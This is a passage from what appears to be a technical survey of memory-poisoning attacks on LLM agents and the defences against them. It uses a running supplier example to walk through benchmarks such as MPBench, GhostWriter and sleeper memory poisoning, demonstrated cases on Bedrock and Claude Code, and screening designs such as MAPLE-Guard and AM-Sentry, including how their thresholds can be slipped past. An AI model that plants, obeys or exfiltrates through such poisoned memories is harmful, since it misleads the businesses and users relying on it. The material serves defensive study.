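A patient attacker can avoid all of these signals. One note about a new supplier fits the research agent's role, adds little to its volume and contradicts nothing, because the company has no record of that supplier. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, includes two kinds of attack that are harder to see than a single openly harmful entry. In one, the attacker splits the content among several plausible entries that cause harm only when an agent retrieves them together. One note might say that Supplier A ships through a certain port, and another that the port is closed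 until spring. The buying agent would then wrongly infer that Supplier A can't ship through that port until spring. In the other, an entry appears neutral until a particular context makes it harmful.

The attacker also benefits when the buying agent stops ordering from Supplier A, because no new deliveries will contradict the note. The old slips still contradict it, but they become less convincing as they age.

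### Authenticated writers and narrow permissions

Each process that writes to shared memory should have its own credentials and sign its entries. Otherwise, an outsider or a less trusted agent could write in the research agent's name, and the writer field in the provenance record would be unreliable.

A subverted agent still signs correctly, so a valid signature identifies the key that signed an entry but can't establish who controlled the agent at the time or whether the statement is true. Signatures are still worth having because the other defences rely on accurate metadata. Xiong and colleagues, for example, assumed that the records of writer, source and scope are reliable, and did not test an attacker who forges them.

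Narrow permissions limit what a compromised agent can falsify. In their survey, Ding and colleagues describe designs that set access rules by role and by individual field, and others that accept only updates of a specified type and log each one. The company could let only the records agent write delivery rates and only a named employee change the list of approved suppliers. The research agent could still describe a supplier's products, so an attacker who controlled it could invent a fault in Supplier A's steel but could not alter Supplier A's delivery rate.

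This works only if the buying agent gets delivery rates from the delivery-rate field. If it also reads free-text notes and gives them equal weight, the research agent can get around the restriction by writing "misses its deadlines" in a product description. Read permissions matter too. Ding and colleagues conclude that checking each agent separately is not enough when the shared store can carry compromised content to agents that should not receive it.

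### Private memory and review before sharing

An agent's notes should be private by default, and sharing them should be a separate step. A false note would then mislead later research sessions but would not reach the buying agent. However, the buying agent would also have to wait for true findings.

Keeping the memory on a company's own machine does not provide the same separation. Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory stores everything locally, which removes the risk from other customers of a cloud service, but other agents on the same machine can still read what a compromised agent has stored.

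*PerMIT* (2026), a protocol for sharing agent memories across a community, has a strict promotion step. An entry is eligible only if it has the required label and confirmed provenance. A model may nominate an entry but not submit it. The owner must approve the submission, and the system records that decision. Each identity may make only a fixed number of submissions per period, and an item that re-enters the process counts as a new submission.

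Under these rules, an attacker who controls the agent still needs the owner's approval to publish an entry, and the cap makes it harder to wear the owner down with a flood of requests. This protection depends on the quality of the review. A purchasing manager who sees the Supplier A note next to the delivery slips will probably reject it, but the same manager will probably approve every note if forty routine ones arrive each day without slips. It makes sense to save human review for entries that could change a costly decision, and to show the reviewer evidence from a source other than the agent that wrote the entry.

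An entry that fails a check can go into quarantine, where people can inspect it but agents cannot retrieve it. When it is unclear whether the entry is true, this is better than deleting it immediately. If Supplier A has begun to miss deadlines, the reviewer can release the note. If the note is false, the company still has it as evidence.

### How MAPLE-Guard combines these controls

MAPLE-Guard checks an entry when an agent writes it, when the system promotes it to shared memory, when an agent retrieves it and when another agent reuses it. The main tool is a risk score from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of eight signals:

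*r* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Provenance has a weight of 0.24. Lineage, which counts signs that the entry has passed between agents or come from outside, has a weight of 0.20. Most of the remaining weight goes to the entry's wording, including claims that it has already been verified, instructions to reuse it, phrases that tie it to a particular answer, and possible triggers. Repeated answers among the retrieved entries have a weight of 0.04, and distrust of the writer has a weight of only 0.02. The software calculates all this with fixed text patterns and arithmetic, without calling a language model.

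The promotion check is the strictest, since a promoted entry can reach every agent. It quarantines an entry that scores 0.34 or more, while the retrieval check blocks at 0.48. The write check quarantines at 0.50 if the provenance or lineage signal is also high. Each check also has other rules. To be promoted, an entry needs a trust value of at least 0.62 and must not be marked as coming from outside. When an entry is written, MAPLE-Guard rejects it if it appears to contain passwords or keys. It puts a warning in front of some doubtful entries but keeps their text.

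The published rules can be applied to the Supplier A note. Suppose the system marks the note as unverified, gives it a trust value of 0.65 and records that it has passed between agents once. Its provenance signal is 0.39, made up of 0.24 for being unverified and 0.15 for being a shared entry with trust below 0.70. The lineage signal is 0.18, and distrust of the writer has its default value of 0.5. If the wording is plain, the other signals are zero:

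*r* = 0.24 × 0.39 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

This is far below every threshold, so the note would reach the buying agent unless its separate hazard value was high. The scorer can detect a suspicious origin or suspicious wording, but the note has neither.

MAPLE-Guard can correct such mistakes. After each task, every memory an agent used gains 0.03 in trust if the task succeeded and loses 0.05 if it failed. But somebody has to know that the task failed, and an order from a more expensive supplier looks like a success when it arrives on time.

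### MAPLE-Guard's measured effect and cost

Xiong and colleagues paired five benchmarks with five published attacks and kept the same settings throughout. The table shows their results for gemma-4-31B. PIGuard is a prompt-injection detector that they adapted to screen memories at retrieval. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks that met the benchmark's standard for success, then the percentage of damaged outputs.

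| Benchmark | No defence | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.0 / 75.1 | 14.7 / 55.6 | 56.2 / 5.8 |
| LongMemEval (long chat histories) | 38.2 / 67.8 | 55.4 / 4.1 | 42.3 / 0.7 |
| AppWorld (actions in apps) | 24.1 / 68.8 | 24.8 / 0.3 | 95.3 / 0.0 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 75.1 / 28.7 | 78.5 / 22.5 | 78.7 / 21.8 |
| InjectAgent (tool use) | 14.8 / 84.4 | 60.5 / 32.3 | 33.3 / 56.1 |

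MAPLE-Guard did best on AppWorld and worst on InjectAgent, where more than half the outputs were still damaged and PIGuard beat it on both measures. On AppWorld, PIGuard eliminated nearly all damaged outputs, but the agents completed hardly more tasks than they did without a defence, so both measures are necessary. On LongMemEval, using the two systems together gave 69.6% task success, more than either gave alone.

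A separate experiment on AppWorld tested which parts of the system were responsible. Every version used the same model and starting conditions.

| Version | Task success (%) | Damaged outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAPLE-Guard | 88.4 | 0.1 |
| Checks at retrieval only | 65.0 | 21.6 |
| All checks, but no updates to a memory's usefulness score | 68.1 | 17.4 |
| All checks, but no feedback on correct answers | 67.7 | 16.3 |

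Filtering at retrieval was not enough. In another test, on LongMemEval, Xiong and colleagues removed one check at a time. Removing the promotion check did the most harm, lowering task success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raising damaged outputs from 0.9% to 14.5%.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to use the system. All four checks were still running, but the damage rose from 0.1% to 16.3% without feedback on correct answers. That feedback came from the benchmark's answer key. A purchasing department has no such key, so it should expect results closer to the last row unless it can find another reliable measure of success.

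The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With 50 agents, damaged outputs fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the guard. An attacker who did would find its text patterns easier to avoid, because they are fixed and the code is public.

MAPLE-Guard's measured overhead was low. Without an attack, it changed task success by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Token use (the amount of text the models processed) fell by 35.0% on MMLU and 27.8% on InjectAgent, but these figures come from only five tasks per benchmark, and Xiong and colleagues did not show that the system ran faster. For most companies, keeping reliable metadata and judging the outcome of each task would probably take more effort than running the system.

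### SuperLocalMemory's trust score

MAPLE-Guard gives almost no weight to the writer's reputation, whereas SuperLocalMemory relies on it. Each agent has a trust score that changes with its behaviour, and an agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. Bhardwaj describes two different formulas for the score. In the first, an agent starts at 1.0 and each new signal changes its score as follows:

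*t*ᵢ₊₁ = *t*ᵢ + *δ* / (1 + 0.01*n*)

Here *n* is the number of signals so far and *δ* is the size of the new one. A consistent write adds 0.01, a contradictory write subtracts 0.02, and a burst of activity subtracts 0.025. The division makes each signal count less as the agent's history grows.

This helps a sleeper agent, which has a long record of good behaviour. If the score cannot rise above 1.0 and contradictions are the only bad signal, a new agent is blocked after about 42 contradicted entries, while an agent with 100 good signals is blocked after about 84.

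Bhardwaj's test used the second formula, in which trust is an estimate of how often an agent behaves well. The score is *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* grows with good evidence and *β* with bad. It starts at 2/(2 + 1), or 0.667. In the sleeper test, which ran for 200 operations, an agent behaved normally for the first 100 and then began to write contradictory content. Its score fell 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249, which put it below the blocking level, and no honest agent lost access.

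If each operation had counted once, the sleeper would have finished at 102/203, or about 0.50, and kept its access. The test must therefore have given bad evidence more weight than good, or recorded less of the good. The 72% also depends on the sleeper repeatedly contradicting known facts. A defender can't learn from it how many false entries the sleeper stored before the system blocked it, or what would happen if it stored only one.

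Suppose a simpler scoring rule starts the research agent at 0.9, subtracts a tenth of its current score after each contradicted entry, and removes write access below 0.5. The score falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48, so it takes six contradicted entries to block the agent. Entries that nobody contradicts don't affect the score, so the agent could store a hundred false notes, have five of them contradicted and continue to write. Even after the sixth, the block stops only new entries, and the buying agent can still retrieve the old ones.

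Making the score stricter penalizes honest agents. If scores never recover, an agent that makes one mistake a month loses its access within half a year. But if they do recover, an attacker can stay above the threshold by mixing true notes with false ones. Better checking helps more than changing the threshold. The company could regularly compare a sample of the research agent's notes with delivery slips and other records the agent cannot edit, which can catch false notes even when no other agent disputes them.

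## When a malicious tool response is summarised into memory

Signatures, permissions and trust scores are all checks on the agent that writes a memory entry. They help little when an uncompromised research agent reads a rival's web page and saves what it found, because the agent is genuine and the entry fits its role. The attacker doesn't need credentials and only has to put text where the agent's tools will fetch it.

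### From web page to stored belief

Suppose the rival's page claims that Supplier A let down three large customers last year. The research agent's tool returns the page's text and address. At this point, an investigator could still see the exact words and their source, and could clearly tell the page's text from the user's request.

That separation weakens once the text enters the context window. The software may label the page as tool output, but the model processes the label, the page, the request and the system prompt as one sequence of text. Dash and colleagues point out that this sequence has no structural division between data and instructions, so the model can follow a sentence on the page that reads like an order. The window also contains text from many other sources, and the model cannot reliably identify where each passage came from.

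The source and the original wording disappear when the agent summarises the session. An undated paragraph under the rival's logo, saying that "some customers reported" delays, may become a plain statement that Supplier A has a record of missed deadlines. A filter that looks for the page's exact text will not match the summary, and a reader will not see the vague phrasing that might have made them cautious. An outsider can also influence when the agent summarises, because a long tool response fills the context window and can trigger compaction while the page is still in it.

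The stored summary keeps the same wording, but the session that contained the page has ended, and the buying agent later retrieves only a note from the research agent. If the software loads memory into the system prompt, a sentence from a stranger's website ends up among the operator's standing instructions. This helps an attacker because the AgentCanary results suggest that many agents examine their own memory less than new input.

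### Why a plain statement is enough

Under a standing write policy, the rival's page can get a false claim into memory without telling the agent to remember it. An agent researching suppliers will store a claim about a supplier's deadlines because the claim is relevant, whether or not it is true.

Dash and colleagues call this a weak-signal attack because the text contains no pattern that marks it as hostile. Detectors built for prompt injection miss many of these attacks. An attacker can also fake a record of a successful past task in the format of the agent's own records. The agent may then store it as a precedent and repeat its steps. Repeating a claim can also help the attacker, because a summariser tends to treat a claim that appears several times, even in different words, as important.

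A planted procedure can become more entrenched with use. HERMES revises its skills after running them and treats every step that caused no error as validated. It therefore counts a harmful step as validated again each time the step runs without error, and later steps may come to depend on it.

### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email, and the material contains planted text. After the session, a judge model searches the agent's memory for the attacker's intended entry or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a related request, and the judge decides whether the agent's response follows the planted entry. Dash and colleagues call this second measure "retrieval success", but it measures whether the agent's behaviour changed, and only in cases where the write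 to memory succeeded.

OpenClaw and HERMES both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings. In the table, "end to end" is the product of the two measured rates, which estimates the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Effect if stored | End to end | HERMES: stored | Effect if stored | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
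| Open command to remember | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| False statement of fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| Invented record of past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
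| Planted step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

The row for false statements of fact is the closest to the Supplier A case. These statements changed later behaviour in about one in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than one in four on HERMES.

The model was the same, so the difference must come from the software and prompts around it. Dash and colleagues give two main reasons. First, HERMES has a more permissive write policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, so it stores more of what it reads. Second, it loads memory automatically at the start of each session, which helps explain the gap in behavioural effect. The experiment can't show how much each design choice contributes, because the two agents differ in other ways. Testing HERMES with automatic loading switched off would help separate the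 effects.

Write success is also a poor guide to harm within a single agent. On OpenClaw, the command that waited for the user's agreement entered memory almost four times as often as the open command, but it had much less effect once stored, so the two were almost equally successful overall.

MPBench tested only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, it placed the hostile text next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. It also labelled the text as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real web page comes without that warning, which could make the attack more successful, but a real agent might never open the page or might overlook the planted sentence among many others. Three of OpenClaw's write rates do not match any whole number of cases out of the 600 in their class, so some cases are probably missing from the results.

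MPBench made one later request for each stored entry, whereas an entry in a deployed agent's memory is available to every later session. If the agent had an independent 17.4% chance of following the entry on each related request, the chance that it would do so at least once in ten requests would be 1 − 0.826¹⁰, or about 85%. That estimate is probably too high, because a search that misses an entry once will often miss it again. OpenClaw's low single-session rate can still understate the risk to a company whose buying agent places orders every day.

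### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which does nothing until a later conversation touches on the subject. (The agent itself is uncompromised, unlike the sleeper agent that Bhardwaj describes.)

Pulipaka and colleagues paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference for a brand, and 200 concerned actions it might take with tools. They used an automated search to find a reusable attack text that could carry many different false memories. To test the later stages, they started new conversations with 400 of the false memories but without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false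 memory.

The table shows how often each model stored the false memory when it controlled its own memory, and how often a memory already in its context affected its response to a related request. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Conversation: stored | Conversation: used | Actions: stored | Actions: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 42 | 97.0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 54 | 91.5 | 79 |
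| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 69 | 6.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 83 | 67.0 | 89 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78 | 81.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 85 | 88.5 | 80 |

A model that rarely stores false memories may still act on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of false memories about actions, but once one was in its context, it affected 60% of related tasks. When several agents share a store, such a model may read false memories written by a model that stores them more often.

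Storage rates were lower for every model when a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save. GPT-5.5's rate for conversational memories fell from 99.8% to 75.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 64.2% to 13.6%.

When a request was related to the false memory, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The assistant can then follow it and still appear to do what the user asked. For example, a buying agent might avoid Supplier A and find another firm's steel at a slightly higher price.

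Across all stages, attacks on conversation succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases with related requests, depending on the model, and attacks on actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. With unrelated requests, the success rate did not exceed 5% for any model. The study's headline range of 60% to 89% is higher because it covers only the last stage, after the assistant has retrieved the memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked in the main tests, so these counts show that the attack also works on real products, but not how often it usually succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 24 out of 25, for example, is far above its rates in the table.

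### GhostWriter

An attack by email may not require the user to do anything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an office assistant that processes emails and calendar invitations as they arrive. In one example, an attacker sends an email claiming a colleague has changed address. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

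Torres and colleagues call the attack GhostWriter and tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five published memory systems with four models. Each system began with memories of a simulated working week. On average, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted content. The activation rate, meaning how often that content changed their behaviour after an ordinary request, averaged about 60%. Torres and colleagues say they measured activation after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be lower.

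The 98% success rate is a poor measure of how persuasive the emails were, because the systems tested tend to keep every interaction and an attacker mainly has to get a message delivered. The few failures came from two systems that rewrite content before saving it and sometimes lost the planted part.

Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt-injection text not adapted to memory. The assistants stored it about as often as the GhostWriter emails, but it affected later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases, largely because the assistants seldom retrieved it. A company that counted only the hostile entries in its store would have rated the two attacks equally serious.

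Each GhostWriter attack came in two tones, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. The softer version still corrupted information and caused leaks, but it was much less likely to make an assistant exceed its normal limits, such as by sending an email without the user's review, because the assistants tended to treat a polite suggestion as optional. A false fact may therefore be enough to mislead the buying agent about Supplier A, but getting it to ignore a spending limit would probably take something closer to a command.

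### A file the user asked the agent to remember

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with eleven models in multi-turn conversations. In one case, a user asks the agent to read an operations runbook left by a previous administrator and save its main conventions to memory. The runbook contains legitimate entries about health checks and log rotation, along with planted conventions that call for including credentials in documentation. All eleven agents saved the planted conventions. A routine summary in the next turn exposed nothing, but when the user then asked for a guide for a new colleague, every agent included the credentials.

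A rule that only users may trigger memory writes would not have prevented this, because the user asked for the write. The user approved the file as a whole, probably without knowing what was in it. Showing the user the exact entries before saving them would give a better chance of catching the planted ones.

The case is weaker evidence about long-term memory than it first appears, because all five turns belonged to one conversation and the runbook was probably still in the context window when the agent wrote the guide. A test in a new session would show whether the stored entry alone was enough to produce the same result.

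Across the whole benchmark, hostile content in a single tool response triggered the intended harm in 13.6% of cases, compared with 40.9% for a single user message. Ma and colleagues counted a case if the harm occurred in at least one of three runs. They suggest the rate was lower for tool responses because models give more weight to users' instructions than to tool outputs and because OpenClaw adds safeguards to tool outputs. The user's request to save the runbook may have weakened that protection by making the model treat the file as partly authorised by the user.

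### Why the rates differ so much

The success rate of this route varies widely. OpenClaw stored 8% of false facts in MPBench, while the assistants in the GhostWriter study stored nearly everything. One reason is the write policy. If an agent saves every email, an attacker doesn't have to persuade it to save a malicious one.

The attacker's effort matters at least as much. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their optimised text with a simpler attack that hid the false memory in a made-up user review. GPT-5.4 stored 3.0% of the conversational memories from the fake reviews and 99.4% of those from the optimised text. DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79.0% even from the fake reviews. MPBench used fixed templates, so its low rates on OpenClaw might not hold against an attacker who refines the text until it works.

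As in AgentCanary, the software around the model matters too. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with memory set-ups modelled on those of Claude and Gemini than with its own. Claude was still comparatively resistant to false memories about actions in more permissive set-ups. Pulipaka and colleagues think this may come from its safety training.

Whether a planted entry changes the agent's behaviour also depends heavily on the later request. MPBench and GhostWriter both followed the planted entry with a request on the same subject, so their behavioural results show what happens when a relevant request comes up but don't measure how often one does. For the Supplier A note, that frequency would depend on how often the company buys steel.

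All of these experiments also begin with hostile text in front of the agent. For a particular company, the chance of harm from one planted page is roughly

P(harm) = P(read) × P(stored | read) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(effect | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". The studies measure the last three factors, separately or together, but none measures the first. A research agent that browses freely and one that opens only approved sites could have the same benchmark scores but very different risks.

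### Cases on commercial products

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates the whole route on a commercial platform. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites, and it kept a separate memory for each user. At the end of a session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers could keep these memories for up to 365 days.

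In the demonstration, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a travel page that contains hidden text. The hidden text targets the summariser and is unrelated to the user's question, so the assistant answers normally and the first conversation looks harmless. The summariser then copies the attacker's instructions into memory. In later sessions, the assistant follows them by secretly sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

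Unit 42 used the default summary prompt and left Amazon's optional protection, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the Guardrails prompt-attack policy provides effective protection. Unit 42 didn't test that claim in its demonstration, and it reported no success rate for the attack. It says the problem is prompt injection in general, not a flaw in Bedrock. According to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, the product Unit 42 tested is now called Bedrock Agents Classic and no longer accepts new sign-ups, though existing customers can still use it.

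MemoryTrap, the flaw in Claude Code, is better evidence about what happens after a false memory enters the store. Cisco used it to make the coding agent give users insecure and manipulated guidance. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler says that a single poisoned memory could spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of a task. The case is weaker evidence about summarising than Unit 42's, because the malicious content arrived with a dependency that the developer had agreed to install, and installed code can often write files without the model's involvement.

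Anthropic's fix, in Claude Code 2.1.50, gives stored entries less authority but doesn't check whether they are true. The Cisco researcher who wrote OWASP's account calls it the right fix for the path the team found, but asks how many other tools still trust summaries, retrieved context and local files by default.

Researchers demonstrated both cases, which shows that attackers could use this route but not how often they do. Dash and colleagues list the Bedrock case among "real-world incidents", although the only victim was a user Unit 42 invented. They also list a report from Microsoft's Defender research team, *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), about what Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that planting lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory is practical.

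The profit motive fits their results, in which commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant and data theft among the harder ones. It also makes the attacks hard to count, because a victim may never notice the loss. For example, a company's buying agent might pay slightly too much for steel because a rival's page once disparaged Supplier A.

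## Screening what is written after a tool call

A company that lets its research agent read the open web can't keep every false claim out of the agent's context window, but it can control what the agent copies from there into memory. The first step is to decide what the agent may store, before any filter runs.

### What the agent may store

Dash and colleagues recommend giving the agent a precise list of what it may and may not store, which they call the simplest first line of defence. Under a standing policy to save anything relevant, the agent would save the rival's claim about Supplier A. As evidence for their recommendation, they cite OpenClaw, which has a more conservative policy than HERMES and lower storage rates, though the two agents differ in other ways too.

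The research agent's list could allow product ranges and prices but exclude judgements of a supplier's reliability, which the delivery log already covers. The software should enforce the list, for example by accepting only entries that fit a fixed form, because the model may fail to follow a rule in its prompt.

The strictest policy is to store nothing new. Gao, Xia and colleagues tried this in *MemPoison*, their benchmark for poisoned memory. (A different paper shares the name.) With every new entry rejected, only 3.7% of the agents' responses matched what the attacker wanted. But the agents correctly answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a genuine update.

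A company can also store a claim but limit its use, as Louck's design does. The rival's claim could stay in memory for a person to look into, without affecting any order.

### Asking the user first

The company must also decide whether outside content may enter memory without anyone's approval. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that Forcepoint, which sells security products, proposes giving each memory a risk score. The system would then reject high-risk memories, quarantine them, mark them as untrusted or ask the user to confirm them. The article gives no test results for the proposal.

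A "yes" typed into the conversation does not safely confirm a memory entry. In the MPBench attack that waits for the user's agreement, the agent asks an ordinary question, the user says yes, and the agent stores an entry the user has never seen. Software outside the model should therefore show the user the exact entry and its source, and apply the user's answer only to that entry.

Even then, the user may not know whether the entry is true. A purchasing manager can confirm that she wants to save a note about Supplier A, but she would need to check the delivery log to know whether the supplier missed its deadlines.

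Frequent requests probably also lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve entries without reading them, but MPBench did not measure this because its users were simulated. As with review before sharing, the company should ask only about entries that could change a high-stakes decision, and it can leave an entry in quarantine if nobody answers. It could save product descriptions to memory as untrusted without asking.

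### What the summariser must keep apart

Compaction can undo these decisions by mixing the rival's page with the user's instructions. Dash and colleagues recommend compaction filters that distinguish trusted from untrusted content. One way to do this is to write one summary of the user's messages and the company's records and another of everything from outside, then trust each summary as much as its sources. The software has to separate the texts before the model reads them.

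The outside summary should say who made each claim and when, and keep any hedging. "A competitor's undated page says some customers had delays" is much less likely to mislead the buying agent than "Supplier A misses deadlines". The summariser should also count a claim once, however often the same source repeats it.

Rewriting entries before storing them stops some attacks. *MEMSAD* (2026) tested AgentPoison, an attack that relies on specially optimised text to make the agent retrieve a planted entry. The memory system Mem0 uses a language model to rewrite entries, which reduced the attack's retrieval success to zero but added about three seconds per entry. However, a false statement about Supplier A is still false after it is paraphrased. In tests by Gao and colleagues, poisoned entries corrupted 67.9% of responses when the system stored them intact and 56.6% when it split them into separate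 facts.

### Four prompt-injection detectors

Dash and colleagues used MPBench to test whether four prompt-injection detectors also protect memory. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, DataFilter is a model with 8 billion parameters, and PromptArmor prompts a general model with 70 billion parameters to look for attacks. "Explicit markers" are patterns such as a command to remember something. All figures are percentages.

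| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught, with explicit markers | Caught, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
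| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

PromptArmor had the best balance, but it missed more than half of the attacks that had no explicit markers. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks.

Retraining the detectors on memory poisoning helped little overall. It made CommandSans far more usable by cutting its false alarms. PIGuard caught more of the attacks without markers, but its false alarms rose sixteenfold. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse. No retrained detector caught as many as half of the attacks without markers.

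Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model on their GhostWriter emails. PromptArmor caught 85% of the emails containing orders but only 6% of those containing false claims or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

A detector can't identify a plausible false claim from its wording because a true claim can have the same wording. Suppose two web pages contain the same sentence about late deliveries by Supplier A. A customer whose steel arrived late wrote one, and a rival invented the other. A detector given only the sentence must pass both or block both. To tell them apart, it would need information about who published each page or what the delivery records show.

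PromptArmor's 42.5% is consistent with this. The planted facts in MPBench serve goals such as stealing credentials or bypassing identity checks, so their subject matter can make them look suspicious, whereas the subject matter of a made-up delivery record does not.

### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is malicious and the agent reads 100,000 inputs. PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 malicious ones and miss 32. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, or 999. The share of alarms that are real is then

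68 / (68 + 999) ≈ 6%

A reviewer would have to check about sixteen alarms to find one attack. Checking all 1,067 alarms at two minutes each would take about 36 hours, and the reviewer would soon learn that nearly all of them are harmless. A reviewer who has to check every alarm is therefore likely to grow tired and miss attacks, even if each alarm is easy to judge.

Retraining looks worse under the same calculation. The original PIGuard would raise about 38 true alarms and 330 false ones, so 10% of its alarms would be real. The retrained version would raise 48 true alarms and about 5,325 false ones, so less than 1% would be real.

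The 6% is uncertain. Dash and colleagues collected 2,997 harmless examples, but several of their false-alarm rates don't correspond to a whole number of false alarms out of 2,997. All of the rates fit a sample of 300. If that was the sample size, PromptArmor's 1.00% represents three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The share of alarms that are real would then range from about 25% down to 2%.

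The best remedy is to send reviewers fewer harmless inputs. The company could limit human review to a narrow stream, such as outside text that would change a supplier's bank details, where a larger share of inputs may be malicious. If that share were 1 in 50, about 58% of PromptArmor's alarms would be real. For other inputs, the system can quarantine flagged entries automatically, and a person can review an entry only when an agent needs it.

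### AM-Sentry's saving policy

Torres and colleagues designed a defence called AM-Sentry that checks an entry's source and purpose as well as its wording. It has a saving policy, which controls what enters memory, and a retrieval screen, which checks stored entries before the agent sees them. The team tested three versions of the saving policy, each using a language model as a judge.

The loosest version asks only whether the information might be useful later. The middle version has the judge score four properties from 0 to 1: how identifiable the origin is (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), what type of entry it is (*t*) and how useful it is (*u*). The software then calculates

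*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

and stores the entry if *U* is above 0.4 and *V*, the measure of vulnerability, is below 0.6. An instruction has a *t* of 1, contact details 0.1 and a fact 0. *V* is therefore zero for every statement of fact, whatever its source. If the judge rates the rival's claim as essential but unreliable, *U* is 0.6 and the claim enters memory. A false change of email address would also pass the vulnerability test.

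The strictest version uses a model as a judge to score each entry on a seven-item checklist. It rejects an entry immediately if the judge flags that the entry could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. Otherwise it takes a weighted average of the other six scores, which cover sensitive data, source, contradictions, instructions, whether anyone can verify the entry and whether it has a clear use. A second model then reviews the scores and source details for signs that the entry manipulated the first judge.

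The softer GhostWriter emails were more difficult to screen out. Under the loosest policy, GPT-5.4-mini stored about 97% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stored 80%. Under the middle policy, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash each still stored at least 70%. Under the strictest policy, these three models stored an average of 15%, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist, stored 77%.

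The result depends heavily on how the judge interprets the first item. Any useful note about a supplier can change what the buying agent does, so a judge that applied the item literally would reject most of the notes the company wants to keep.

A model-based check also adds about 1.2 seconds per entry, according to *MEMSAD*, compared with less than a millisecond for the paper's own statistical detector. *MEMSAD* suggests using the model only for borderline entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly starts with keyword rules and calls a model when they are inconclusive. This saves money, but a plausible false fact may pass the first filter and never reach the model.

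### Checking against existing memory and the source

Existing records can expose a false claim whose wording looks normal. Gao and colleagues tested a contradiction check that compares each new entry with trusted memories and gives it a risk score:

risk = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*)

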